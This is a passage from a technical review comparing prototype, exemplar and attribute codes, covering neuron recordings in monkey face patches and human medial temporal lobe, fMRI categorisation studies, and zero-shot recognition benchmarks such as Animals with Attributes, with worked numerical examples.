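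Another limitation is that researchers had tested the axis code only on unfamiliar faces, according to *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024). An animal has no reason to store an exemplar of a stranger, so these tests could miss exemplar units for individuals it knows. In the exemplar model, the exemplar could lie anywhere within a wide range, which reduces but doesn't remove this problem.

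### Tuning relative to the average face

In 2006 David Leopold and colleagues reported a different kind of tuning in the anterior part of the inferotemporal cortex, the region that contains the face patches. Chang and Tsao describe this tuning as V-shaped, with activity lowest for the average face and rising as faces departed from it. If the average face counts as the prototype of faces in general, such a neuron is the opposite of a prototype unit, since it signals how unusual a face is.

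Exaggerating a face raises the response under both V-shaped and axis tuning, so caricatures can't be used to distinguish them. An "anti-face", which lies on the other side of the average, can. If a person has a wide face and close-set eyes, the anti-face has a narrow face and wide-set eyes. An axis neuron that prefers the person should respond less to the anti-face than to the average face, whereas a V-shaped neuron should respond more. Chang and Tsao's neurons behaved like axis neurons, and their activity kept falling beyond the average. Chang and Tsao describe their results as inconsistent with the 2006 study, though they note that it did not specifically target AM. The two studies could have sampled different neurons, so the conflict does not show that V-shaped tuning is absent from the region.

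Responses to extreme caricatures are also hard to interpret. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* points out that nobody knows exactly how the brain represents faces far from the average. If the brain begins to process a very distorted face as an object, a face neuron's activity could drop because the image no longer counts as a face, so the drop would not be good evidence of a stored prototype.

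### Axes that change within a tenth of a second

Later recordings are also evidence against the idea that each neuron has one fixed axis. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from the face patches of three monkeys, using 1,525 human faces in the main analysis and 1,392 other objects. They placed all the images in a 60-dimensional space derived from AlexNet, a network trained to classify images. For each neuron, they estimated one axis from its responses to objects and another from its responses to faces.

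If a neuron projects all images onto a single axis, estimating that axis from faces and from objects should give the same result. In the middle lateral face patch, the two estimated axes were essentially uncorrelated, and the axis estimated from faces explained none of the variance in responses to objects. AlexNet units, which have a single axis by construction, gave correlated axes in the same test, so using different image sets does not by itself explain the mismatch.

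Timing explained much of it. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, neurons used roughly the same axis as for objects, which pointed from objects towards faces. At around 100 milliseconds, the axis for faces switched across the whole population in less than 20 milliseconds. No such switch occurred for objects. In the two main dimensions of the space, 62 per cent of neurons in the middle lateral patch reversed their tuning, as did 57 per cent in AM somewhat later. Responses to faces also became sparser, and neurons became tuned to finer differences between faces.

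Shi and colleagues interpret this as a change from detecting faces to telling them apart. A decoder trained on the early responses failed completely to reconstruct faces from the late ones, and one trained on the late responses also failed on the early ones. With enough neurons, reconstructions from late responses were easier to identify than those from early ones.

The early signal resembles an attribute unit for "looks like a face", and the late signal resembles one for some property that varies among faces. Projection onto an axis describes the responses at each stage. But the meaning of the neuron's activity depends on the time and the kind of image, so no single label, such as "wide face", fits the whole response.

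The switch can also look like local tuning. In one example neuron, activity over the whole response rose as objects became more face-like, but fell as faces moved further in the same direction. Plotting all the images together could suggest that the neuron prefers a point between the objects and the most extreme faces. The responses to control images are evidence against this. Pictures of animals with their heads hidden sometimes drove the neurons more strongly than faces did, but caused no switch, while some degraded faces caused one despite producing weak responses. Shi and colleagues suggest that connections within the face patch cause the switch.

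### Concept cells and the one-object question

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and amygdala, that each seemed to respond to one particular person, landmark or object. According to *Simple and complex cells revisited*, these neurons fired for very different images of the same subject, and in some cases for the written name. The best-known example responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston. Researchers call such neurons concept cells.

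They quickly became part of the argument about grandmother cells. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces that term to a joke in a 1969 lecture by Jerome Lettvin, whose recordings from frogs had impressed Barlow. In Lettvin's story, a surgeon removes the brain cells that represent a patient's mother, then moves on to grandmothers. Barwich argues that scientists never defined the idea precisely. It was unclear whether a grandmother cell should respond to one's own grandmother or any grandmother, and whether it should respond to her voice or the smell of her house as well as her face.

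Many neurons must respond to any given person. A few electrodes sample only a tiny fraction of the neurons in the medial temporal lobe, so if only one neuron responded to Jennifer Aniston, researchers would almost certainly never have found it. Whether each of these neurons responds to nothing else is much harder to test. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and objects, and a neuron responds to a random 50 of them. If an experiment uses pictures of 100 of these things and finds one that activates the neuron, there is still a 61 per cent chance that none of the other 99 will. Most such neurons would therefore appear to respond to only one thing, even though each responds to 50.

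Some concept cells respond to more than one person, so they are not strict one-object units. Cao, Todorov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Modulation of Single-Neuron Activity in the Human Amygdala and Hippocampus*, describe the standard account, in which a neuron may respond to people who are related in meaning, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton, but not to people who merely look alike. Such a neuron could be a broadly tuned prototype unit in a space of meanings where the Clintons are close together, or a high-threshold unit for an attribute such as "US politics in the 1990s".

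Responses to written names show that what a concept cell represents can't be purely visual, because the words "Jennifer Aniston" look nothing like her face, but they don't show the form of the cell's tuning. Testing that would require a space that captures how people and places are related in a patient's memory, and inputs that vary gradually within it, neither of which photographs of separate celebrities provide.

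### Neurons tuned to a region of object space

Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, analysed 3,173 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of epilepsy patients across four experiments. In the main experiment, which accounted for 874 of the neurons, patients viewed 500 photographs, ten from each of 50 categories, and pressed a button whenever a picture was the same as the one before.

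The researchers used an image-recognition network to extract features from the pictures, then arranged the pictures on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar items close together. They plotted each neuron's firing on this map and smoothed it. To find areas where the neuron fired more than expected, they compared the result with 1,000 versions in which they had shuffled the pictures. They counted a neuron as region-coding if it had a large enough connected area of this kind.

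By this criterion, 89 of the 874 neurons (10 per cent) were region-coding. A test for axis coding was passed by 3.2 per cent, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. A typical region included about 22 pictures from five or six categories. Each category had ten pictures, so the region usually covered only part of each one.

These neurons therefore have local tuning without being tied to a single category. Suppose that typical chairs are at (0, 0) in a feature space and typical tables at (1, 0), and that a Gaussian unit with σ = 1 peaks halfway between them, at (0.5, 0). It responds at 0.88 of its maximum to both, but at only 0.04 to an unusual chair at (0, 2.5). The unit is as selective as a prototype unit, but its peak is not at the average chair or the average table, and an object in either category won't necessarily get a strong response.

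One of the recordings also shows a neuron whose activity followed visual similarity instead of the label. A picture of a room that contained images of apples was labeled "apple", but it appeared on the map among indoor scenes with chairs. The neuron responded to the chairs and to this picture, but not to the other apples.

The study also shows that a neuron can be highly selective and still respond to more than one kind of object. By a separate test, 121 of the 874 neurons were selective for categories. Of these, 39 responded to a single category and 82 to several. For 45 of the 82, the preferred categories were neighbours on the map, as expected of a neuron with one broad peak. The other 37 responded to categories in separate parts of the map, which neither a single Gaussian peak nor a single direction explains well. Cao and colleagues tested kinds of object, not particular people, so the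 figures can't be applied directly to concept cells.

The evidence for region coding has some weaknesses. If the test has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, about 40 of the 89 neurons could have passed by chance. The method may also count some direction-tuned neurons as region-coding. A neuron with a high threshold, like the sparse neurons in AM, would fire only for pictures far along its axis, and these could form a connected patch at the edge of the map. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the patch might end up in the middle. Cao and colleagues obtained similar results with other ways of making the map, including principal component analysis, so this distortion is a less likely explanation.

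The test for axis coding in human neurons was less sensitive than the one used for monkey neurons. It assumed a purely linear relation between features and firing, without a curve to allow for thresholds, and most pictures appeared only once. Some of the apparent difference between monkey and human neurons may therefore come from the methods. The brain areas also differ. The amygdala and hippocampus receive information that the visual cortex has already processed, so local tuning there would be compatible with axis coding in the visual cortex.

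The regions generalised weakly to new pictures. For each of 22 neurons, the researchers located the region with one set of photographs and tested it with another. Pictures inside the region produced stronger responses on average, but the effect was small and only just significant in a one-sided test.

In a memory experiment, patients recognised pictures from inside the neurons' regions more often than other pictures. But the regions were not very stable. Of 116 neurons with a region while patients were learning the pictures, only 30 also had one during the recognition test, and in 16 of those the two regions overlapped by more than half. In 2022 Cao and colleagues had found that region coding for computer-generated faces did not depend on whether patients were judging trustworthiness or dominance. Changing the judgement may affect region coding less than moving from learning to remembering.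 A prototype unit that loses its peak when the task changes can't serve as a permanent label for a category.

### Prototypes and exemplars in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the combined activity of many neurons. Psychologists have used it to test whether people who learn a new category compare each item with a prototype or with remembered exemplars. They fit a mathematical model of each theory to a person's answers, calculate how similar each item should seem to the prototype or the exemplars, and look for brain areas whose activity varies with those values.

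The first studies disagreed. In 2013 Mack and colleagues found that activity in parts of the occipital, frontal and parietal cortex fitted the exemplar model better. In 2018 Bowman and Zeithamova found that the prototype model fitted better in the anterior hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (2020) reports an attempt to find both kinds of representation in the same people. The task used two species of cartoon animal, "Febbles" and "Badoons", with eight features that each had two possible forms. The two prototypes shared no features, and every training animal differed from its prototype in two features. People studied examples in four rounds, with a test after each, then took a longer final test.

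The models are hard to tell apart because they usually predict the same answers. Suppose each species has four training animals, each differing from the prototype in its own pair of features. Let the similarity between two animals be e^(−d), where d is the number of features in which they differ. Let the probability of answering "Febble" be the similarity to Febbles divided by the total similarity to both species.

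| Test animal | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| Febble prototype | Over 99% | 98% |
| Training Febble | 98% | 95% |
| New Febble, also two features from the prototype | 98% | 88% |

Both models predict that people will do best on the prototype, even if they have never seen it. Only the exemplar model predicts that they will do better on familiar animals than on new ones that are equally typical. During the learning rounds, people classified 83 per cent of the familiar animals correctly, against 77 per cent of equally typical new ones. In the final test, the difference was no longer significant, and the prototype model fit 66 per cent of individuals better than the exemplar model did.

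The brain activity in the scans changed in a similar way. During learning, activity matched the prototype model in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and anterior hippocampus, and the exemplar model in the inferior frontal gyrus and lateral parietal cortex. In the final test, only the activity matching the prototype model remained.

In Blank and Bayer's *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* (2022), 62 volunteers learned a single category of dot patterns, all distortions of one prototype, and then decided whether new patterns belonged to it. The prototype model fitted 12 people better, the exemplar model fitted 20 better, and there was no clear difference for the other 30. Blank and Bayer found prototype signals in visual and parietal areas, but evidence against them in the hippocampus and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where the 2020 study had found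 them. They found exemplar signals in the hippocampus when they analysed patterns of activity, but evidence against them there when they analysed the overall level of activity.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Cartoon animals have features that people can list and remember, but they have to judge dot patterns as a whole. Blank and Bayer note that people with damage to the hippocampus can still learn dot-pattern categories fairly well. If so, the location of a prototype signal depends on what people have to compare, and no single area stores prototypes for every category.

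Even a perfectly consistent fMRI result would not show how single neurons are tuned. Suppose a voxel, the small volume of brain that provides one fMRI measurement, contains eight attribute units, each active when a different Febble feature is present. Their total activity is 8 for the Febble prototype, 7 for an animal that differs from it in one feature and 6 for one that differs in two. The voxel's signal therefore tracks similarity to the prototype exactly, even though each unit responds to only one feature.

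Exemplar units can produce the same illusion. Suppose a voxel contains one broadly tuned unit for each of the four training Febbles, and each unit responds at e^(−d/4). The voxel's total response is 2.43 to the prototype, 2.10 to a training animal and 1.95 to an equally typical new one. It responds most to the prototype even though each of its units responds most to a training animal.

The direction of the signal also does not always match what prototype units would produce. Blank and Bayer found that activity in some visual areas rose as patterns became less similar to the prototype. Analysing patterns across many voxels avoids some of the problems of averaging, but, like cross-condition generalisation, it describes the geometry of a population, and different kinds of unit can produce the same geometry. These studies are evidence about the comparisons people make when they categorise, but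 they do not establish how single units are tuned.

### Learned prototypes as predictors of brain activity

Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026), in *Prototypes of the Mind*, use prototypes differently, as a set of descriptions for predicting fMRI responses. They start with DINOv3, a large vision network that converts an image into features for each small patch. A second network merges and processes these features into 64 patches per image, then compares each patch with 1,000 learned prototype vectors. It keeps the 128 highest scores and rescales them to add up to 1. The network learns its prototypes without image labels, by using these scores to predict the features of the next patch in the image.

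To predict brain activity, the researchers combine the scores across patches and fit a weighted sum to each voxel. They tested this on eight people who had viewed photographs of natural scenes, in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies, places or words. Across eight such areas, the mean correlation between predicted and actual responses rose from 0.338 with the original DINOv3 features to 0.394 with the prototypes. The higher figure is 70 per cent of the ceiling set by noise and 88 per cent of what a more complex, nonlinear model scored. Prototypes also raised the average correlation for two other vision networks. Exceptions were rare, but in a wider set of 12 areas, the prototypes did slightly worse for both networks in the retrosplenial cortex, which responds to places.

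This improvement doesn't show that the brain contains prototype units, and Chen and colleagues say that their prototypes need not correspond to biological ones. The improvement may come from additional trained layers rather than the prototypes, because the new features passed through these layers before being compared with the prototypes, while the DINOv3 baseline did not. Isolating the effect of the prototypes would require testing the same layers without them.

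The prototypes are also not locally tuned in the sense used here. Chen and colleagues compute the scores with a plain dot product, which grows with the length of the input vector, although they describe the scores as cosine similarities. Suppose there are only two prototypes and a patch scores 2 and 1, which the rescaling turns into 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling the patch's features doubles the scores to 4 and 2, which become 0.88 and 0.12. Exaggerating the input therefore makes the leading prototype more active, whereas a Gaussian unit would eventually respond less.

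These prototypes also differ from category prototypes in content, because each one represents something that recurs in image patches. Some are most active for images of one category, such as zebras or aeroplanes, while others are active for several. The area that responds to written words had high weights for prototypes that were active for clocks, stop signs and the fronts of buses, all of which carry lettering. A prototype that responds to lettering is more like an attribute unit than a prototype of a category such as buses.

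In an appendix, Chen and colleagues compare the prototypes with features from a standard sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv3. For each of three brain areas, they show the images that most strongly activate the five prototypes and the five autoencoder features with the highest weights. For an area that responds to faces, the leading prototypes were active for close-up faces, while the autoencoder's features were active for a mix of faces and text. For an area that responds to bodies, the prototypes were active for sports scenes, while the autoencoder's features were active for close-up faces or animals that were hardly moving. The autoencoder did better for a place area, where most of its leading features were active for outdoor scenes.

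Judging sets of images by eye leaves room for interpretation, and the paper's tables include no prediction scores for the autoencoder, although Chen and colleagues state in the appendix that the prototypes predicted brain responses better. Besides using prototypes, their network differs from the autoencoder in having extra layers and learning by predicting the next patch. Like many sparse autoencoders, it scores each input with dot products and keeps only the highest scores. The comparison is therefore between two ways of learning direction-tuned features, and the clearer images may result more from the training task than from anything specific to prototypes.

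## Which code transfers better to categories never seen in training

A recording shows how a neuron responds, but not whether a different code would have worked better on something new. Engineers can build both codes and give them the same test. Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar's experiments with new objects didn't include an attribute code, but other computer-vision researchers compared the two kinds of code directly several times between 2009 and 2017. Image recognition has improved so much since then that the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, though the reasons one code did better than the other have dated less.

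Researchers usually trained one set of classifiers to recognise named attributes and another to recognise particular people or kinds of animal. Both sets used the same type of classifier, so the comparisons concern what the units represent, not the form of their tuning.

### Two photographs of a stranger

*Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) describes systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Nobody in the test photographs appeared in the training data.

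The attribute code had 65 classifiers for properties such as "male", "round face" and "wearing lipstick". Each was trained on at least 500 faces with the property and 500 without it. Online workers supplied the labels, and the researchers kept only the about 125,000 on which three workers agreed.

The other code used what Kumar and colleagues call simile classifiers. Each one measured how closely one part of a face, such as the mouth, resembled the same part of a particular reference person's face. With 60 reference people, eight parts and six types of image measurement, there could be up to 2,880 classifiers. Training them required no labels beyond the names of the people in the photographs.

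A final classifier compared the units' outputs for the two photographs. For each unit, it received |a − b| and the product ab, where a and b are the unit's outputs for the first and second photographs. The difference is small when the outputs agree, and the product is positive when both fall on the same side of the unit's decision boundary. The classifier gave more weight to outputs near the boundary, where a small difference matters most.

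On 6,000 pairs of faces, divided into ten parts for testing, the attribute code classified 83.62 per cent correctly and the simile code 84.14 per cent. Each code's accuracy had a standard deviation of more than one percentage point across the parts, so the half-point difference is weak evidence that the simile code is better. Using both codes together raised accuracy to 85.29 per cent. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the codes carry complementary information. For example, a man and a woman might both have eyes like Salma Hayek's and a nose like Meryl Streep's, and the attribute code's "male" unit would separate them. But the gain over the simile code alone was 1.15 points, which is also within the variation between parts. People shown the same faces, tightly cropped, were right 97.53 per cent of the time.

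The simile classifiers compared parts of faces, so they were not holistic prototype units. The attribute classifiers also relied on similarity to stored examples. Both kinds of classifier were support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, which, like Edelman's modules, compute a weighted sum of Gaussians centred on training examples. The weights are positive for examples of the property and negative for counterexamples, so a "round face" unit responded to faces that resembled stored round faces more than stored faces of other shapes. Units in the two codes computed their responses in the same way, but the codes differed in which faces counted as positive examples.

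### Naming an animal from its attributes

Kumar and colleagues' system had a photograph of each stranger to work from, but in zero-shot recognition the system gets only a description of each new category. *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) introduced Animals with Attributes, a widely used test of this ability. It has more than 30,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and a list of 85 attributes for each kind. The system trains on 40 kinds and then has to identify the animals in photographs of the other ten. The attributes describe each kind of animal rather than each photograph, so adding a new animal takes one list instead of a label for every picture.

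Their main method, direct attribute prediction, trains one classifier per attribute on the known animals. It then gives image x the class c with the highest value of

∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

Here aₘᶜ is the value, present or absent, of attribute m in the description of class c. The numerator is the probability that the attribute's classifier assigns to that value, and the denominator is the share of training classes with that value. Dividing by this share stops very common attribute values from counting as strong evidence.

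Suppose the system has trained on six of the eight animals described earlier, with the zebra and the swan held back. Half of the six are striped, half are winged and a third are large. For a photograph of a zebra, the classifiers give probabilities of 0.9 for "striped", 0.8 for "large" and 0.1 for "winged". The zebra's score is then (0.9/0.5) × (0.8/0.33) × (0.9/0.5), or about 7.8, while the swan's is about 0.1.

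Multiplying the terms assumes that the attributes are independent. *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) identifies this as a significant limitation because the assumption is generally wrong. In the example, if the "striped" classifier mistakenly gives 0.1 for the zebra, the zebra and the swan tie at 0.86. If we then add a redundant attribute, "patterned coat", whose classifier always gives the same answer as "striped", the mistake counts twice and the swan's score is nine times the zebra's.

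Lampert and colleagues also tested an indirect method that passes through the known animals. A classifier first estimates the probability p(yₖ | x) that the image shows each known class yₖ, and the system then uses the attributes of those classes:

p(aₘ | x) = Σₖ p(aₘ | yₖ) p(yₖ | x)

Suppose the classifier gives the zebra photograph a probability of 0.5 for "horse", 0.3 for "chipmunk" and 0.2 for "eagle-owl". Chipmunks and eagle-owls are striped, so "striped" gets their combined probability, 0.5. By the same method, "large" gets 0.7 and "winged" gets 0.2, and the zebra scores 3.4 to the swan's 0.8. A prototype code needs a conversion before it can use a description, and this is one way to do it, using the attribute lists as the link. Like the landmark method, it depends on graded responses. If the classifier gave "horse" a probability of 1, "striped" and "winged" would both get zero, and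 so both candidates would score zero.

The direct method was clearly better, naming 40.5 per cent of the photographs correctly compared with 27.8 per cent for the indirect method, according to lecture slides by Gao (2016) that share the paper's title. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and an ordinary classifier with labelled examples reached 65.9 per cent. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2013), in *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories*, extended the study to two more datasets and again found that attributes allow recognition without any pictures of the target classes. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, retested both methods with features from a neural network. The direct method did better on all five datasets with the usual division into training and test classes, and on four of the five with a stricter division.

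This is evidence for attribute units, but it comes from only one way of using known classes. The indirect method converts the responses to known animals back into attributes, which discards any information about resemblance that the 85 attributes do not cover.

### Borrowing the classifiers of similar animals

Rohrbach, Stark and colleagues (2010), in *What Helps Where*, tested a method that needs no attributes at all. It recognises a new animal by its resemblance to known ones, scoring class z as

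∏ₖ (p(yₖ | x) / p(yₖ))^wₖ

where the weight wₖ reflects how closely known class yₖ is related to z. Only the five most closely related classes get a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For example, the system recognises a leopard partly by how strongly the tiger classifier responds.

Rohrbach and colleagues took the weights from text by measuring how closely the names of two animals are related in WordNet (a database of English words arranged by meaning), in Wikipedia, and in web and image searches, where they counted how often the two names occurred together. They used the same sources to fill in attribute lists automatically and also tried lists that people had compiled.

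The table gives results for the ten unseen animals in Animals with Attributes. The first measure, the area under the curve, is the chance that a picture of a given animal scores higher than a picture of another animal, so guessing gives 50 per cent. For the codes that depend on text, each row shows the combination of sources with the largest area.

| What the classifiers recognised | Source of the links to new animals | Area under the curve | Pictures named correctly |
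|---|---|---|---|
| 85 attributes chosen by people | People | 78.5% | 34.7% |
| 85 attributes chosen by people | Text | 71.6% | 27.8% |
| 74 body parts found in WordNet | Text | 71.6% | 26.9% |
| Groups of animals similar to a named one | Text | 76.1% | 33.5% |
| Single known animals | Text | 79.7% | 34.1% |

Hand-made attributes did about as well on average as direct similarity, but the results varied by animal. They did better than direct similarity based on image searches alone for the hippopotamus (75 against 64 per cent) and worse for the giant panda (64 against 70 per cent).

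Attributes did much worse than direct similarity when the lists of which animals have which attributes came from text. Some of these lists were very poor. In WordNet, the animals most related to "striped" were the elephant, seal, mouse and bat. Such errors harm an attribute code both in training, because the list determines which pictures train the "striped" classifier, and in testing, because it determines which new animals the system expects to be striped. Only errors in the weights affect direct similarity, because a tiger classifier always trains on pictures of tigers.

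The codes in the fourth row fall between the other two. A unit for "giraffeness" learns from every known animal that is similar enough to a giraffe, so its content is shared across categories even though it is defined by resemblance to one of them.

A follow-up study supports the view that poor lists caused most of the attribute code's deficit. In *Combining Language Sources and Robust Semantic Relatedness for Attribute-Based Knowledge Transfer*, Rohrbach, Stark and colleagues (2012) combined several text sources by taking the median of their rankings, which reduced the effect of a mistake in any one source. For "long leg", individual sources ranked the bat, the mole or the seal among the top three animals, whereas the first mistake in the combined ranking was the bat in ninth place. The researchers also enlarged the list to 164 attributes by grouping animals with similar values on related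 attributes, which could yield a combination such as "black and white". Fusing the classifiers based on different text sources then gave an area under the curve of 79.5 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for hand-made lists and 79.9 per cent for direct similarity. All three figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of several settings, judged on the test pictures, but there is almost no difference between the codes.

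### When familiar animals are among the test pictures

The standard test contains only unseen animals, so a system never has to distinguish an unseen leopard from a tiger it was trained on. When Rohrbach and colleagues added the unused pictures of the 40 known animals to the test, direct similarity fell from 79.9 to 76.4 per cent. Hand-made attributes barely changed, from 79.2 to 79.4 per cent, and the best text-derived attributes fell slightly, from 79.5 to 78.9 per cent.

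This is probably because a system that recognises leopards with the tiger classifier gives tigers an even higher leopard score than it gives leopards. Attribute classifiers are less prone to this error because each learns from a more varied group of animals.

The Gaussian prototype units defined earlier show when the problem arises. If the weights add up to 1 and all units have the same σ, then

∏ₖ exp(−wₖ‖x − pₖ‖² / 2σ²) = C exp(−‖x − p̄‖² / 2σ²)

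where p̄ = Σₖ wₖpₖ is the weighted average of the known prototypes and C is a constant. Direct similarity therefore has the same effect as placing a new prototype unit at the average of the old ones. Suppose the system recognises the zebra, at (1, 1, 0), by its resemblance to the horse, at (0, 1, 0), and the chipmunk, at (1, 0, 0). With equal weights, the new prototype is at (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is equally far from the zebra, the horse, the chipmunk and the mouse. If the horse gets a weight of 0.7, the new prototype moves to (0.3, 0.7, 0), and a horse gets a higher zebra score than a zebra does. Adding the eagle-owl with equal weight moves it to (0.67, 0.67, 0.33), and the zebra becomes the closest of the eight animals.

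The method therefore works best when known animals surround the new one, and poorly when the new animal lies beyond them, because an average cannot fall outside the range of the points averaged. Rohrbach and colleagues' classifiers were not Gaussian units, so the calculation only illustrates the difficulty. It also suggests that the readout is the cause. In the example of the eight animals, the graded pattern across prototype units still distinguishes a zebra from a horse, but multiplying the responses together discards that difference.

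### Two hundred unseen categories

The test on fifty mammals was small, and people had chosen the attributes with mammals in mind. In *Evaluating Knowledge Transfer and Zero-Shot Learning in a Large-Scale Setting*, Rohrbach, Stark and Schiele (2011) repeated the comparison on 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained on about a million pictures from 800 categories and tested on the other 200. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the system's five best guesses, so random guessing would be wrong 97.5 per cent of the time.

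The attribute code was wrong for 70.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 66.6 per cent for direct similarity. ImageNet had no list of attributes, so the researchers took 811 body and object parts from WordNet, such as "wheel" and "backrest", and used text to link them to categories. They think the weaker result was partly due to this list, which left out colours, textures and habitats. The follow-up study on animals makes that explanation reasonable, but nobody had hand-made lists for 1,000 categories to confirm it.

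A third method did slightly better than either, with an error rate of 65.2 per cent. It used WordNet's tree of categories, in which a bell pepper is a kind of pepper and a pepper is a kind of vegetable. To recognise an unseen kind of pepper, the system averaged the scores of classifiers for the broader groups above it and for its known neighbours in the tree. The broader groups alone gave an error rate of 66.7 per cent, and the neighbours alone gave 72.8 per cent. Like an attribute unit, a "pepper" unit has content that several categories share, but it covers only one branch of the tree, whereas "striped" applies to zebras, tigers and wasps. The method's success is therefore evidence for shared content but not for abstract attributes. The method also had better information about the new categories than the other two, because people had built the tree by hand.

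In a separate experiment, all 1,000 categories had training pictures. Ordinary classifiers, one per category, had an error rate of 37.6 per cent. The attribute code's error rate was 43.8 per cent, even after another classifier had learned how much weight to give each attribute. The attribute code was slightly better only when each category had ten training pictures.

### Same code, different readout

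In 2014 Mohammad Norouzi and colleagues proposed another way to use known classes, called ConSE. It represents each class by a list of numbers s(y), which can come from word statistics or from attributes. For a new image, the system finds the T most probable known classes and averages their lists, weighted by probability:

(1/Z) Σₜ p(yₜ | x) s(yₜ)

where Z is the sum of the T probabilities. It then chooses the unseen class whose own list is closest to this average. With the horse, chipmunk and eagle-owl probabilities used above, the average is (0.5, 0.7, 0.2), which is closer to the zebra than to the swan.

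Xian and colleagues compared this method with a dozen others on the same image features. They also found that the usual tests were flawed, because the network that produced the features had been trained on six of the ten supposedly unseen animals, including the leopard and the giant panda. These were among the 1,000 ImageNet categories it had learned to recognise. All the methods did better on such categories than on the rest. Xian and colleagues therefore created stricter splits in which no test class is among the 1,000.

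The table shows the percentage of pictures named correctly, averaged over classes, for five of the methods on three of the datasets. The first figure in each cell is for the usual split and the second for the stricter one.

| Method | Scenes (72 unseen classes) | Birds (50) | Animals (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 38.9 → 39.9 | 37.5 → 40.0 | 58.7 → 46.1 |
| Indirect attribute prediction | 17.4 → 19.4 | 27.1 → 24.0 | 46.9 → 35.9 |
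| ConSE | 44.2 → 38.8 | 36.7 → 34.3 | 67.9 → 44.5 |
| Semantic similarity embedding | 54.5 → 51.5 | 43.7 → 43.9 | 67.5 → 61.0 |
| Attribute label embedding | 59.1 → 58.1 | 53.2 → 54.9 | 80.3 → 62.5 |

ConSE beat direct attribute prediction on three of the five datasets with the usual splits, but only on an earlier version of the animal dataset with the stricter ones. The apparent advantage of using known classes rather than attributes therefore depended on which classes were tested. The stricter splits use different test classes, which may be harder for other reasons, so overlap with the network's training may not explain the whole drop.

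On scenes, ConSE was right about twice as often as indirect attribute prediction, which is more surprising because the two methods are so similar. In these tests, s(y) was a class's list of attributes, so if T covers all the known classes, ConSE's average is the same set of numbers that the indirect method computes as attribute probabilities. The main difference is that ConSE then picks the class with the closest list, while the indirect method multiplies the probabilities. Errors can accumulate in a product over 102 attributes, many of them correlated. Rohrbach, Stark and Schiele had found a similar effect on ImageNet, where averaging the scores of intermediate classifiers instead of multiplying their probabilities cut the error rate from 80.1 to 71.6 per cent in one test.

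Semantic similarity embedding comes closest to Edelman's way of reading a prototype code. It describes the image and each unseen class as mixtures of known classes, then picks the unseen class whose mixture best matches the image's. It beat direct attribute prediction on all five datasets with the stricter splits. A code based on known classes can therefore transfer better than one based on named attributes if the readout compares whole patterns. The method still needs attributes, because it computes each unseen class's mixture from that class's attribute list.

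Attribute label embedding was better still on four of the five. It scores image x against class c as

θ(x)ᵀ W φ(c)

where θ(x) is the list of image features, φ(c) is the attribute list of the class, and W is a matrix that the system learns. The product θ(x)ᵀW has one number per attribute, and each number is a projection of the image features onto one direction. This looks like a layer of attribute units without thresholds, but training rewards the system for choosing the right class and not for getting each attribute right. The number in the "striped" position may drift towards anything that helps to separate the training classes. The best results in the table therefore support direction tuning combined with descriptions in terms of attributes, but not the stronger claim that each unit should signal the attribute whose name it carries.

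### What changed along with the code

None of these studies changed only the code. The table lists the main differences.

| Study | Labels | Units | Image features | Overlap with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Attributes: about 125,000 labels from workers. Similes: names of 60 people | 65 attributes, up to 2,880 similes | Designed by hand | No shared people |
| Rohrbach and colleagues (2010) | Attributes: lists from people or text. Similarity: text | 85 attributes, 40 known animals | Designed by hand | None, until they added pictures of known animals |
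| Rohrbach and colleagues (2011) | Text for both | 811 attributes, 800 known categories | Designed by hand | No shared categories |
| Xian and colleagues | The same attribute lists for every method in the table above | Scenes: 102 attributes, 645 known classes. Birds: 312 and 150 | From a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories | Six of ten animals on the usual split, none on the stricter one |

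The number of units matters because a longer list of measurements can carry more information, whatever the units represent. Kumar and colleagues' simile code did no better than their attribute code, despite having over forty times as many units. This doesn't clearly favour attributes, because many of the similes were near-duplicates, with six classifiers judging the same part of the same person's face. Xian and colleagues' scene dataset has more known classes than attributes, while their bird dataset has fewer. Direct attribute prediction beat ConSE on both with the stricter splits, so the number of units alone doesn't explain that result.

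Labels are harder to equalise because an attribute code needs someone to choose the attributes and say which categories have them. This knowledge is part of what the system transfers. Xian and colleagues could not use attributes for ImageNet's 21,000 categories because no attribute lists existed, so they used word statistics instead. Where good lists exist, comparing an attribute code with a code based only on category names tests the value of the lists as well as the units.

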